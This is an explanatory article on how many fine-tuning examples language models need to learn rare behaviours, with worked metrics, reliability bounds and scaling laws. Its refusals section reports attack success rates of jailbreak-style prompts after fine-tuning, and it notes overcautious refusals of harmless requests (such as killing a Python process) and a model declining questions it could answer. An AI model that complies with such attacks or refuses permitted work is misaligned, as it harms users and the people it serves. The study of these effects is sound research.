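# How many examples a language model needs to learn a rare behaviour in fine-tuning

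## What does it mean for a model to have learned a rare behaviour?

Fine-tuning is further training that adapts a language model to a particular use, after initial training has given it general abilities. Developers use it to improve what a model already does and to teach it behaviours it seldom or never shows, such as answering in another language on a cue, calling a particular software tool, or asking a question when a request is unclear. A behaviour here means a describable way of responding to a describable kind of input, so that a test can show whether it is present. In published experiments, the number of training examples needed to teach one ranges from a few dozen to several thousand, partly because "learned" can be defined in different ways. It may mean that the model shows the behaviour on most suitable inputs, that it does so on nearly all of them, or that it also does not show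 the behaviour on other inputs.

Consider an assistant that should ask a clarifying question when a request is ambiguous and answer directly otherwise. For example, "What were net sales?" is ambiguous if the accounts on the screen cover two years. Suppose 1% of the requests it receives are ambiguous.

### From pretraining to fine-tuning

A language model is a large set of numerical weights that together assign a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), given the text so far. Pretraining sets those weights through prediction of an enormous body of text. Supervised fine-tuning continues the process on a far smaller set of pairs, each an input and a desired response. For an input x and a response of T tokens y₁ … y_T, training lowers the loss

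loss = −[log p(y₁ | x) + log p(y₂ | x, y₁) + … + log p(y_T | x, y₁ … y_T−1)]

which is large wherever the model gave the correct next token a low probability. With natural logarithms, a token at probability 0.003 adds 5.8 to the loss, one at 0.5 adds 0.7, and one at 0.9 adds 0.1. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Overcoming Prior Barriers*, give this as the standard form, and *RAC* (2026) applies it to a model that learns to write clarifying questions for a search system. The formula contains no term for "asking". The behaviour arises because training makes certain tokens likelier after certain inputs, and much of the work probably falls on the first few: once a reply has begun "Which year", the rest is easy to predict.

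Training moves in gradient steps. At each step the training program takes a batch of examples, calculates how the loss on them would change if each weight moved slightly, and shifts all the weights a little in the direction that lowers it. The learning rate sets the size of the shift. An epoch is one full pass over the data. In *Beyond Distribution Matching* (2026), one epoch over about 61,000 examples, in batches of 128, took 478 steps. Su and Healey (2026), in *Clarification Is Not Enough*, taught two models to ask clarifying questions with batches of 32 and eight epochs, so each training dialogue supplied eight exposures. (An exposure is one occasion on which training processes an example, repeats included.)

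A behaviour's count is the number of training examples that show it, and its share is the fraction of the training data they make up. If 100 of 10,000 examples show the behaviour, its count is 100 and its share is 1%. A random batch of 128 examples then contains about 1.3 of them on average, and more than a quarter of such batches contain none.

Full fine-tuning adjusts every weight. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, leaves each original weight matrix W fixed and trains two much smaller matrices, B and A, whose scaled product it adds to W. This saves a lot of memory and seems to reduce quality only slightly, at least at the data sizes that matter here. O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge (2026), in *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, trained nine models on 5,000 examples from each of four commercial tasks. Full fine-tuning matched or beat LoRA in all 72 comparisons, but LoRA achieved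 a median 98% of full fine-tuning's improvement in loss while training 3% to 13% as many parameters. *LoRA Without Regret*, a technical article by the AI company Thinking Machines, found the two methods equal on small and medium datasets. LoRA needs a higher learning rate, though, about 33 times higher in the first study and about 10 times higher in the second. A LoRA run at a learning rate chosen for full fine-tuning may therefore appear to need more examples than it does.

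### Two senses of "rare"

Much confusion comes from using "rare" in two senses. A behaviour can be rare because the fine-tuning data contain few examples of it. It can also be rare because the pretrained model assigns it low probability and so seldom shows it unprompted, regardless of what the fine-tuning data contain.

Wang and colleagues have a measure for weak support, the prior barrier. They treat pretraining as having spread support, π, over many possible patterns of response, of which the target θ* is one. The prior barrier is the largest value of

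log [π(θ) / π(θ*)]

over all patterns θ that differ appreciably from the target. If the pretrained model supports "always answer at once" 300 times as strongly as "ask when the request is ambiguous", the barrier is log 300, or about 5.7. At zero or below, no competitor has the advantage (the "head" case); above zero, at least one does (the "tail" case), and the fine-tuning examples have to make up the difference. Nobody can read π directly off a model's weights. How often the untrained model shows the behaviour is only a rough guide to it.

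A behaviour can be rare in the fine-tuning data without being rare in the model's output, and the reverse. A dataset might contain only ten examples of replying in French to a French question, but the model would already do this without them. A developer can also write 5,000 examples of a behaviour that the pretrained model almost never produces. Clarifying questions used to be rare in assistants' replies, but some newer models ask them often. *HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) gave 25 assistants 500 requests that each lacked a crucial piece of information, and scored the replies. Twelve older models scored under 10%, while four of the newest then available scored between 62% and 81%. Fine-tuning one of the older models would therefore hardly teach the same thing as fine-tuning one of the newer ones, even with identical data.

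### Two rates, and what an overall score hides

The success rate is how often the model shows the behaviour on inputs that call for it. The false-trigger rate is how often it shows the behaviour on other inputs. Both matter, because an assistant that responds to every input by asking a question back has a success rate of 100% but is useless, since its false-trigger rate is also 100%.

Training a model to ask questions about vague tasks can also make it ask more often about clear ones. In *When and What to Ask*, Zhao, Fang and Cheng (2026) trained a small model to ask more using reinforcement learning, which rewards good outcomes and needs no example answers. Before training, the model asked on 65% of the vague tasks in one test set and on none of the clear ones. One trained version asked on 94% of the vague tasks and 38% of the clear ones, and another asked on 100% and 50%. The results on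 vague tasks alone would have shown only the improvement. *CLEAT* (2026), which used tasks from the same collection, found that methods with similar asking rates could differ substantially in how well they judged when to ask.

A single overall score is even worse. If 100 of 10,000 requests are ambiguous, an assistant that never asks for clarification can still score 99% by handling the other 9,900 correctly. Su and Healey tested an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on conversations about company accounts. Before fine-tuning, it asked on only 0.3% of the ambiguous turns but still chose the right action 80.7% of the time overall, because about four turns in five were clear. After fine-tuning, it asked on 68% of the ambiguous turns and 1.3% of the clear ones, and its overall accuracy rose to 92.8%.

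Carrying those rates over to the assistant with 1% ambiguous requests gives an odd result. (The calculation assumes that the rates themselves would stay the same, which they might not.)

| Model | Asks on ambiguous requests (of 100) | Asks on clear requests (of 9,900) | Overall score | Macro average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never asks | 0 | 0 | 99.0% | 50.0% |
| Always asks | 100 | 9,900 | 1.0% | 50.0% |
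| Llama before fine-tuning | 0 | 15 | 98.9% | 50.1% |
| Llama after fine-tuning | 68 | 133 | 98.4% | 83.4% |

The fine-tuned Llama scores worse overall than both the other Llama and a model that never asks. A developer who chose between training runs by overall score would discard the run that worked.

The overall score is a pooled, or micro, average, which counts every request once, so common kinds of request dominate. A macro average takes the rate for each kind of request and weights the kinds equally. In the table, it is the mean of how often the model asks for clarification when a request is ambiguous and how often it answers directly when a request is clear. *Model validation in machine learning* (2026) gives a milder example with three classes and 100 observations. Only half the members of one class are correctly identified, and the macro average is 74.4%, compared with a pooled score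 of 80%. Macro averages can also hide failures. With 50 behaviours under test, a complete failure on one lowers the average by only two points, so the results have to include figures for each behaviour.

Precision, the fraction of the model's clarifying questions that were warranted, depends on how common ambiguous requests are in the test set. The published rates for Su and Healey's test imply that about 92% of the fine-tuned Llama's questions were warranted. If only 1% of requests were ambiguous, the same success and false-trigger rates would give 68 warranted questions for every 133 unwarranted ones, a precision of 34%. *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics* (2024) notes more generally that macro-averaged precision changes with how common each class is. Success and false-trigger rates do not depend on the mix of requests in this way, so they are better for comparing experiments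 with different test sets.

All these figures also depend on what the test counts as the behaviour. Su and Healey's fine-tuned Llama asked a question on 68% of ambiguous turns but went on to reach the right final answer on only 19% of them, partly because it asked the wrong question and partly because it mishandled the reply. Whether a given number of examples was enough can therefore depend on which figure a researcher reports.

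### How many test cases a claim of reliability needs

Suppose the assistant correctly asks for clarification on all 60 ambiguous requests in a test. If its true failure rate were p, the chance of 60 successes in a row would be (1 − p)⁶⁰, which falls to 5% when p is about 4.9%. So 60 clean trials show, with 95% confidence, only that the model fails less than about one time in twenty. In general, n trials without a failure bound the failure rate at roughly 3/n. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies the same arithmetic to safety tests and finds that a bound of 1% takes 299 clean trials; a bound of 0.1% takes about 3,000. Even for models that had no failures in a million trials, *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) could bound the failure rate only at about five in a million.

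The usual standard error for a success rate s over n trials, √(s(1 − s)/n), is misleading here. It equals zero when s is 100%, although 60 successes in 60 trials don't prove that the model will always succeed. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) found in simulations that intervals based on this formula are also too narrow in less extreme cases. With 100 questions, nominal 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. The paper recommends the Wilson interval, a standard alternative for proportions, or a simple Bayesian interval. For 57 successes in 60 trials, the 95% Wilson interval is 86% to 98%.

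Small tests are common enough for this to matter. Zhao and colleagues report rates that are all multiples of 1/17 for vague tasks and 1/8 for clear ones, which suggests that they tested 17 vague tasks and 8 clear ones. If so, the false-trigger rate of 38% is three tasks out of eight, and the true rate could be anywhere from about 14% to 69%.

If 1% of requests call for a behaviour, a random sample of traffic needs about 6,000 requests to include 60 relevant ones, so researchers usually write or collect relevant cases on purpose. The false-trigger rate needs a separate, stricter test. With 9,900 clear requests for every 100 ambiguous ones, a false-trigger rate of 1% produces about as many needless questions as useful ones. Cutting needless questions to about a tenth of the useful ones requires a rate near 0.1%, and confirming that rate takes about 3,000 clear requests with no false triggers.

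The arithmetic assumes that trials are roughly independent and resemble the inputs the model will receive in use. Sixty rewordings of one ambiguous request are closer to one trial than to sixty. Even a large test measures only one trained model, and training again on the same data with a different seed (the number that fixes random choices such as data order) may produce a model that behaves differently.

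### Old inputs, new inputs and new kinds of input

The least demanding test is whether the model reproduces the responses it trained on. A model can usually do this after enough passes over the training data (epochs), and its success is little evidence of anything else. In experiments by O'Neill and colleagues, the loss on examples held out of training began to worsen after about two epochs, and further epochs did not improve the quality of the output.

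A more useful test gives the model new inputs of the same kind as the training examples. If the training examples are all about company accounts with the year missing, the test uses other accounts with the year missing. Most published success rates come from tests like this, because researchers usually set aside a random part of the dataset for testing, and that part contains the same kinds of input as the rest.

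Developers often want a model that has learned to ask about missing years to also ask about an unspecified currency, or about the patient's age when a medical complaint omits it. To test this, a researcher has to keep whole kinds of ambiguity out of the training data, and models can do poorly on such tests. *Teaching Language Models To Gather Information Proactively* (2025) fine-tuned two models on synthetic clarification dialogues, then scored them on writing tasks with information missing. Both scored slightly lower than before fine-tuning, with one falling from 0.51 to 0.47 and the other from 0.50 to 0.46. With up to five rounds of questions, fine-tuning raised GPT-4o's score on social science from 0.56 to 0.62 but lowered it on technology from 0.50 to 0.36, so a test on social science alone would have suggested that the training worked.

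## How many examples have been enough in published experiments?

About 30 examples have been enough to make a chatbot much better at holding a conversation, 64 to teach a coding assistant one procedure, and about 250 to keep a model refusing most harmful requests while it learned something else. Specialised tasks in law, medicine and other fields have taken between 50 and 5,000 examples. A model can learn a new fact from a single training example, but only if the example is repeated many times, and the model loses some of what it knew before.

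### Tone, values and conversational style

In *Improving language model behavior by training on a curated dataset* (2021), OpenAI fine-tuned versions of GPT-3, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, on 80 questions and answers that reflected chosen values, for instance that beauty is subjective and that a model should not diagnose illness. Human raters scored the models' new answers from 1 to 5 for how well they fitted those values. The fine-tuned models had higher mean ratings than the original models and than control models trained on book and Wikipedia extracts. The effect was stronger in larger models.

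In *Process for Adapting Language Models to Society (PALMS) with Values-Targeted Datasets* (Solaiman and Dennison, 2021), only 10 of the 80 training questions dealt with subjects on which GPT-3 had done badly. The other 70 covered broad topics, such as why San Francisco doesn't build more housing, while every test question dealt with a weak subject. The count is 10 if the behaviour is "handles these sensitive questions well" and 80 if it is "answers any question in this careful manner". A higher mean rating also doesn't show how often a model succeeds, and some of the smaller fine-tuned models still completed sentences about Muslims with references to terrorism.

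Two years later, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *LIMA*, fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model on 1,000 carefully chosen prompt-response pairs. Human judges rated its answers equal to or better than GPT-4's in 43% of comparisons, and tended to prefer them to those of a model trained on 52,000 examples. Of 50 answers the researchers examined closely, 44 met the request and 25 were excellent. They took these results as support for their "superficial alignment hypothesis", that a model acquires almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining and that fine-tuning mainly teaches it which style and format to use.

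For rare behaviours, this study's smaller counts matter more than its 1,000 examples. None of the original examples was a multi-turn conversation. Adding 30 such conversations and retraining raised the proportion of excellent replies from 45% to 76% and reduced failures from 15 in 42 turns to 1 in 46. With only 46 turns, the true failure rate could still be as high as 11%, and turns from the same conversation aren't independent. For the original model, the researchers chose a version from between the fifth and tenth epochs. If they did the same here, the model saw each conversation five to ten times.

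Adding six examples of documents with a required structure, such as a product page with set headings, reportedly greatly improved responses to similar requests, but the evidence is a few test questions. The original 1,000 examples also included 13 responses that partly or wholly refused a harmful request. The model responded safely to 80% of 30 sensitive prompts, but to only 6 of the 10 with malicious intent. How much the 13 examples contributed is unknown, because there was no comparison model trained without them.

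Later work found that 1,000 examples in the LIMA style are enough for some purposes and far too few for others. Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on the LIMA examples and, separately, on 1,000 school mathematics problems with worked answers. The LIMA model solved 14.7% of the test problems and the mathematics model solved 46.5%. However, when GPT-4o compared their responses using LIMA's instructions for judges, it preferred the LIMA model's in 84% of cases and the mathematics model's in 0.24%.

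The same study separated style from substance by having GPT-4o sort the wrong answers by type of error. Errors of format had fallen about as far as they would after 100 examples. Errors of reasoning kept falling with 1,000 examples and again with the full set of 7,500. Across mathematics, coding, instruction following and questions that need several steps, accuracy P grew with the number of examples D roughly as

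P ∝ D^(1/b)

where b is a constant for each model and task. Each doubling of the data then multiplies accuracy by the same factor. If b were 4, for example, doubling the data would turn 40% into about 48%. Such a curve has no natural point at which the model has had enough examples, although it obviously has to flatten before accuracy reaches 100%.

### Procedures

Coding assistants often receive step-by-step written instructions for a procedure, such as which files to inspect, which commands to run and how to check the result. These instructions take up room in every prompt. In *Skill-to-LoRA*, Zhang and Qi (2026) trained a model to follow such procedures without reading the instructions. They gave a language model the full instructions and had it invent suitable requests and respond to them. They then trained a LoRA adapter (the small added matrices) for Qwen3.6-27B on the requests and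 responses alone.

For one procedure, setting up automated builds and tests in GitLab, the scores were 88.2 with 16 training examples, 86.7 with 32, 93.5 with 64 and 88.2 with 128.

Zhang and Qi suggest that examples beyond 64 mostly repeated what earlier ones had shown and unbalanced the training data. They may be right, but they give only one score per setting, for one procedure, and don't report how much scores vary between seeds, so a difference of five points might be chance. If the comparison used the paper's usual settings of one epoch and 16 examples per weight update, then 16 examples produced one update, 64 produced four and 128 produced eight. The length of training would then have varied along with the amount of data, and 16 examples repeated over four epochs might have done as well as 64.

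The benefit on complete tasks was also modest. With its adapter, the model completed 7 of 10 GitLab tasks, compared with 5 without instructions and 6 with the full text in the prompt. Over 21 procedures, it completed 65 of 210 tasks with adapters, compared with 59 without instructions and 54 with the full text. So 64 examples were enough to replace the written instructions, at least for this procedure, but not to make the assistant reliable.

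### Refusals

Fine-tuning a model on harmless data can make it less likely to refuse harmful requests, and one remedy is to mix some safety examples into the data. To measure how many are needed, Pham, Thalanki and colleagues added between 50 and 1,000 safety examples to 20,000 general instructions in *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting* (2025). They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on the mixture for three epochs and tested it with harmful prompts worded to get past a model's defences. About 58% of these attacks succeeded with no safety examples, 51% with 50 randomly chosen examples, 39% with 100, 27% with 150, 14% with 250 and 9% with 500. Using 1,000 examples lowered the rate only to 7%.

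The randomly chosen examples included helpful answers to harmless requests as well as refusals. When the researchers used only refusals of harmful requests, spread evenly over the different kinds of harm, 150 examples reduced attack success to 20%. Interpolating between the results for random examples gives an estimate of about 200 to reach the same level.

More safety examples also made the model refuse more harmless requests that only sounded dangerous, such as how to kill (stop) a Python process.

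The curve from this experiment doesn't hold for other safety datasets. In *DataRx*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three models on seven tasks, including mathematics, medical questions and translation, with one safety example for every hundred task examples, or roughly 70 to 100 safety examples. The table below gives the average percentage of harmful prompts that got an unsafe response. Aegis and BeaverTails are public collections of safety data, and the researchers drew examples from them at random.

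| Model | No safety examples | Random, from Aegis | Random, from BeaverTails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 20% | 8% | 59% |
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | 19% | 14% | 50% |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 79% | 38% | 88% |

The same number of examples made all three models safer in one case and less safe in the other. The researchers blame noisy examples in BeaverTails, and safety got worse when they increased its share of the data. They brought Llama 3 down to 14% even with BeaverTails by choosing the examples that differed most from what each model would have said anyway. The number of safety examples therefore means little unless we also know what they contain.

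### Specialised tasks

The broadest set of measurements comes from Je and Raffel (2025), in *Efficiently Estimating Data Efficiency for Language Model Fine-Tuning*. They fine-tuned every weight of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on 30 tasks from fields such as law, medicine, finance and customer service, mostly sorting texts into categories or answering questions. For each task they trained on 50, 100, 200, 500, 1,000, 2,500 and 5,000 randomly selected examples. To compare tasks, they rescaled accuracy:

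rescaled accuracy = (accuracy − accuracy before fine-tuning) / (ceiling − accuracy before fine-tuning)

The ceiling is human-level accuracy or the model's best accuracy, whichever is higher. A model that starts at 40% on a task with a 90% ceiling scores 0.5 when it reaches 65%.

On some tasks, much of the improvement came within the first 50 examples. Other tasks showed little or no improvement at first, then improved sharply after a certain number of examples. Testing one of these slower tasks with only 100 or 200 examples would look like a failure, even though collecting more of the same data would have worked. Performance varied most between tasks when there were few examples, and it tended to level off before 2,500 to 5,000.

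Two features of the method make the curves look tidier. Where the model's best accuracy was above human level, the ceiling was its best result with up to 5,000 examples, so those curves had to reach the ceiling by 5,000. Where a larger dataset gave a worse result than a smaller one, Je and Raffel used the earlier, better figure, reasoning sensibly that a developer would just use less data. They say such cases were rare, but the substitution means these curves could not show a dip like the one Zhang and Qi saw at 128 examples.

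### New facts

Facts differ from most behaviours because learning one fact helps little with learning the next. A model that has seen many clarifying questions can ask one about a new request, but it can't work out one person's birthday from other people's. Studies of facts also usually report exposures per fact, which are easy to mistake for examples.

The best-known figure is about 1,000 exposures per fact. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) trained models of up to half a billion parameters from scratch on invented biographies that gave details such as a person's birth date, university and employer. The models stored at most about 2 bits of this information per parameter after 1,000 exposures to each fact, and about 1 bit after 100. Each person's details came to 47.6 bits, so a model with 100 million parameters could store those of about 4.2 million people after 1,000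 exposures, and half as many after 100 (ignoring the space that the names take up).

Filling a model's memory took roughly 1,000 exposures, but that isn't the minimum for learning a fact, and there may be no clear minimum. *From Data to Knowledge* (2025) argues that there may be no definite moment at which a model has learned a fact, and treats recall as changing with the number of exposures.

A model can be exposed to a fact 1,000 times without seeing 1,000 different examples of it. Allen-Zhu and Li prepared their biographies in three ways. In one dataset, each person's biography was reworded each time, so 1,000 exposures came from about 1,000 different texts. In another, a language model had written 40 versions of each biography, and training went through them 25 times. In the third, each person had one biography, which was repeated 1,000 times in training. The trained models stored nearly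 the same amount in all three cases, though slightly less in the last two. Fine-tuning studies also repeat their examples. *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition* (2026) describes training Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on 800 medical terms and their codes, with five wordings for each. This gave 4,000 examples, and 100 exposures to each fact after 20 epochs.

This work therefore doesn't support a general rule of "1,000 examples per class". The figure counts repeats, and it comes from models that started with random weights and had to store arbitrary details up to the limit of their capacity. When someone fine-tunes a pretrained model to recognise a class of request, the model can learn something from each example that applies to the others. Some of the 30 specialised tasks needed far fewer than 1,000 examples and others needed more, so no single number fits them all.

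Repeating an example doesn't have the same effect as varying it. In *Knowledge Acquisition During Pre-training?* (2026), repeating the same text improved performance up to about 20 exposures, after which it levelled off and then fell sharply. With paraphrases, performance kept improving up to about 40 exposures. This held only for models with at least 7 billion parameters, and large batches gave much the same protection as paraphrasing. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) compared repeated statements of a fact with varied examples of it. Models trained on repeated statements could often give approximately right answers to questions that required using the fact, but their accuracy was 26 to 28 percentage points lower under strict marking than under lenient marking.

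Fine-tuning can add facts to a pretrained model, but slowly. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) first checked what PaLM 2-S, a Google model, already knew. They asked it each question with 10 different sets of worked examples, collected 17 answers per set, and classed the fact as unknown if none of the 170 answers was right. They then fine-tuned the model on mixtures of known and unknown facts, with one question and answer for each. Accuracy on separate test questions peaked after 5 to 10 epochs, when the model had learned most of the known examples but only a small fraction of the unknown ones. By 50 epochs it reproduced all the unknown examples.

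By then the model had also become worse at recalling other facts. When all the training facts were unknown, accuracy on the test questions fell from 37.5% at the best stopping point to 25.8% after 50 epochs. On questions that the original model had answered reliably, it fell from 95.6% to 55.8%. One example per fact was therefore enough if the only goal was to reproduce the training answers.

### Do small counts only bring out what a model can already do?

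A common explanation for the spread in these numbers is that a few examples can bring out an ability the model already has, while a new ability takes many. Much of the evidence fits. LIMA gave excellent replies in conversation 45% of the time before it had trained on any conversations, so the 30 examples built on an ability it already had. Gekhman and colleagues provide the strongest support, because they measured what the model knew before training it and found that it learned known facts much faster than new ones.

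Their study also includes a neat comparison between a fact and a behaviour. In a dataset where half of the facts were unknown, they replaced the answers to the unknown half with "I don't know". The model learned to apply this to new questions. It answered 59% of the test questions and got 62% of those right, whereas the model trained on the real answers attempted everything and got 43% right. The same questions that were so slow to teach as facts worked well as examples of admitting ignorance. (Admitting ignorance had a price, since the cautious model gave correct answers to only about 36% of all the test questions. It must have declined some that it could have answered.)

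The same pattern appears in refusals. Pham and colleagues scored harm on a scale from 0 to 4. With 50 random safety examples, Llama 3 scored 2.09 and its Instruct version, which had already been through safety training, scored 1.28. With 100 examples, the scores were 1.80 and 0.83. The Instruct model was safer at both counts and improved more with the additional 50 examples.

The explanation accounts less well for high counts. A model may need thousands of examples for a task because the task has many different cases that each need their own examples, even if the model is capable of all of them. Raghavendra and colleagues acknowledge a similar ambiguity in their mathematics results, where a model given more data might be learning to reason better or learning to apply reasoning it already had. They also tested Llama 3 8B on 100 news events from after the end of its training data. It answered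 8% of direct questions correctly before fine-tuning and 32% after fine-tuning on multi-step questions, but those questions contained no newer information, so they did not supply the additional correct answers.

Saying that a few examples were enough because the model "already had" the ability is circular if the only evidence for that ability is that a few examples were enough. Testing the explanation requires a measure taken before fine-tuning, and accuracy doesn't work well. Je and Raffel found that tasks with similar accuracy before fine-tuning could need very different amounts of data. A low score may mean that the model can't do the task, or only that it doesn't know which labels or format the test expects, which is much easier to fix. Repeated sampling with worked examples, as Gekhman and colleagues did it, seems a better test, though they applied it only to facts and to a single model.

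If a model learns a behaviour from few examples, that is fairly good evidence that the pretrained model already had most of what the behaviour required, but needing many examples is poor evidence that the behaviour was new to it.

### The counts side by side

The results in the following table are on different scales. Some are human ratings, others are exact answers or the verdicts of an automatic judge, and the two attack success rates come from different sets of prompts. A smaller count does not necessarily mean an easier behaviour, and few of the experiments looked for the smallest number of examples that would work.

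| What the examples taught | Model | Count | Criterion | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen values | GPT-3, 125M to 175B | 80 | Human rating, 1 to 5 | Higher mean than original and control models | Solaiman and Dennison |
| General assistant style | LLaMA 65B | 1,000 | Researchers' grading of 50 answers | 44 met the request, 25 excellent | Zhou and colleagues |
| Conversation over several turns | LLaMA 65B | 30, added to 1,000 | Replies graded excellent | 45% before, 76% after | Zhou and colleagues |
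| Format of worked answers | Llama 3 8B | 100 | Format errors, judged by GPT-4o | Little further improvement after this | Raghavendra and colleagues |
| School mathematics | Llama 3 8B | 1,000 | Correct final answer | 46.5%, still rising with more data | Raghavendra and colleagues |
| One GitLab procedure | Qwen3.6-27B | 64 | Benchmark score | 93.5, but 88.2 with 128 | Zhang and Qi |
| Refusals, with general instructions | Llama 2 7B | 250, added to 20,000 | Attack success | 58% without, 14% with | Pham and colleagues |
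| Refusals, with task data | Llama 3 8B Instruct | About 70 to 100 | Attack success | 20% without; 8% or 59% with, depending on the dataset | Zhang and colleagues |
| 30 specialised tasks | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 50 to 5,000 | Accuracy relative to a ceiling | Most level off before 2,500 to 5,000 | Je and Raffel |
| Unknown facts, in fine-tuning | PaLM 2-S | 1 per fact, for 50 epochs | Reproducing the training answer | 100%, with damage to other knowledge | Gekhman and colleagues |
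| Invented facts, in pretraining | GPT-2 type, up to 0.5B | 1,000 exposures per fact | Bits stored per parameter | About 2 | Allen-Zhu and Li |

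## Why do small samples so often stop short of high accuracy?

The first examples usually help a lot, and later ones help less. If 100 examples bring a model to 80% accuracy, reaching 90% may take 1,000 and reaching 95% may take 10,000. Some errors remain however much data of the same kind a developer adds. A behaviour with several steps is also harder to get right, because it fails if any step fails. A few hundred examples therefore often produce a model that shows the behaviour, but not reliably.

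### How error falls as examples accumulate

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *When Scaling Meets LLM Finetuning*, fitted a simple formula to the results of fine-tuning on datasets of different sizes:

L(D) = A/D^β + E

D is the number of fine-tuning examples, and L(D) is the loss on test data after training on them. E is the floor, the loss that would remain with unlimited data. A sets the size of the loss above the floor, and the exponent β sets how quickly that excess shrinks as D grows. Because the excess varies with a fixed power of D (a power law), multiplying the data by 2^(1/β) halves it, whatever the starting point.

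The same formula can describe an error rate. Suppose a model gets 20% of cases wrong after 100 examples and the exponent is 0.3. With no floor, the error after D examples is 20% × (100/D)^0.3, and halving the error takes about ten times as much data. In the last column of the table, 4 of the 20 percentage points are instead treated as a floor.

| Error rate | Examples needed, no floor | Examples needed, floor of 4% |
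|---|---|---|
| 20% | 100 | 100 |
| 10% | About 1,000 | About 2,600 |
| 5% | About 10,000 | About 1 million |
| 1% | About 2 million | Impossible |

Early results can easily mislead because the gains shrink as the data grow. If the error rate has no floor, accuracy rises from 80% with 100 examples to 87% with 400, but reaches only 91% with 1,600.

An exponent of 0.3 is just an illustration, and Zhang and colleagues found much lower ones for loss when they fine-tuned models of 1 to 16 billion parameters to translate and summarise. The exponents were between 0.087 and 0.15 when they trained every weight, and between 0.025 and 0.081 with LoRA. At 0.15, halving the loss above the floor takes about 100 times as much data. At 0.025 it takes about a trillion times as much, so additional data hardly helped. The comparison between methods isn't quite fair, because the LoRA runs used 8,000 to 100,000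 examples and the full runs used 100,000 to 25 million. Most developers collect fewer than 8,000 examples of a single behaviour, and these results don't cover the range from ten examples to a thousand.

### Why progress can be slow at first

Lin, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Selecting Large Language Model to Fine-tune via Rectified Scaling Law*, included much smaller datasets. They fine-tuned 30 models on translation, summarisation and general instructions, using between 200 and about 1.6 million examples. On a graph with logarithmic axes, a power law with no floor is a straight line, and a floor makes the line flatten as the data grow. Their curves instead started fairly flat and became steeper. The older formula can't produce that shape, so they proposed a "rectified" law:

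L(D) = B/(D_l + D^β) + E

β and E have the same meanings as before, and B replaces A. The new term, D_l, represents what the model learned about the task in pretraining. With no fine-tuning examples, the loss is B/D_l + E, whereas the older formula would make it infinite. While D^β is small compared with D_l, more examples barely change the denominator. Once D^β is much larger than D_l, the formula behaves like the older power law.

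Suppose D_l is 20 and β is 0.5. The denominator is 20 before fine-tuning, 30 after 100 examples, 40 after 400, 120 after 10,000 and 220 after 40,000. Going from 100 examples to 400 removes a quarter of the loss above the floor, while going from 10,000 to 40,000 removes 45% of it. A pure power law with this exponent would remove half each time. (Lin and colleagues call D_l the "pre-learned data size", but it isn't a count of examples. In this case the fine-tuning data match it at 400 examples, because the square root of 400 is 20.)

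"Slow" here means slow per doubling of the data. The earliest examples still help most individually, since the first 100 remove a third of the original loss above the floor and the next 300 remove only a sixth. The rectified law therefore cannot by itself explain why some of the 30 specialised tasks in Je and Raffel's study improved little or not at all before a sudden rise.

The new formula fitted the measurements with an average error of 0.007 on a logarithmic scale, compared with 0.036 for a version of the older law with the same number of adjustable constants.

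### Tests since 2024

Researchers still use both formulas. *Data Mixing Optimization for Supervised Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2025) and *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* (2026) use a power law with a floor, though the second uses it only for dataset sizes within the range it tested.

In *Scaling Laws of Synthetic Data for Language Models*, Qin, Dong and colleagues (2025) tested the rectified law on error rates instead of loss. They trained three Llama models on between 100,000 and 7.4 million synthetic mathematics problems. Curves fitted to the smaller datasets accurately predicted the error rates at 7.4 million problems, which were 40.0% for the 3-billion-parameter model and 28.7% for the 8-billion-parameter model. The plain power law fitted the smaller model's results badly.

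This supports the rectified law at very large counts, but projections well beyond the data look unreliable. At a trillion training tokens, over 200 times the amount tested, the fitted curves give the smaller model higher accuracy than the larger one (83.1% against 82.6%), which would be odd.

Ye, Zhao and Wang (2025) ran a test at more ordinary sizes in *Fine-Tune, Then Rectify*, using up to 5,000 wine reviews to predict the critics' scores. They trained a small neural network on numerical representations of the reviews, which is simpler than fine-tuning a language model. The variance of the prediction errors closely followed 11.06/D^0.318 + 2.17, where D is the number of reviews and 2.17 is the floor that more reviews would not reduce. The formula gives 3.40 at 1,000 reviews and 2.91 at 5,000, so by then the floor made up three quarters of the remaining variance. However, the constants changed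 substantially when they refitted the curve to resampled data, so the close fit doesn't make the estimates of the exponent or the floor trustworthy.

Most of these formulas also include the number of examples but not how often training repeats them. *Scaling Laws For Data-Constrained Dense Retrieval* (2026) criticises earlier work on search models for assuming that a model is trained on each example only once, when fine-tuning usually involves several passes.

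### What sets the floor

Wrong labels in the test set are one cause. If 3% of the expected answers are wrong, a perfect model scores 97%. Ambiguous cases also lower the score. Suppose one request in ten is borderline, and on these requests experts ask for clarification 70% of the time and otherwise answer directly. A model that always makes the majority choice will disagree with 30% of the labels on those requests, or 3% of all labels. More training data can't remove this error, because the expert's choice can't be predicted from the request.

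A large dataset can outweigh random labelling mistakes in the training data, but five mistakes among 50 examples may substantially reduce accuracy. If the mistakes are systematic, the model learns them, and more data from the same source reinforces them.

The floor also depends on the model's capacity, as Qin and colleagues point out, and on how varied the data are. They generated between 50,000 and 300,000 questions from the same 2,000 documents. Performance levelled off when the additional questions reworded existing ones, but kept improving when the questions combined ideas from the documents in new ways. A plateau may therefore come from the dataset, even if the model could learn the behaviour much better from different data.

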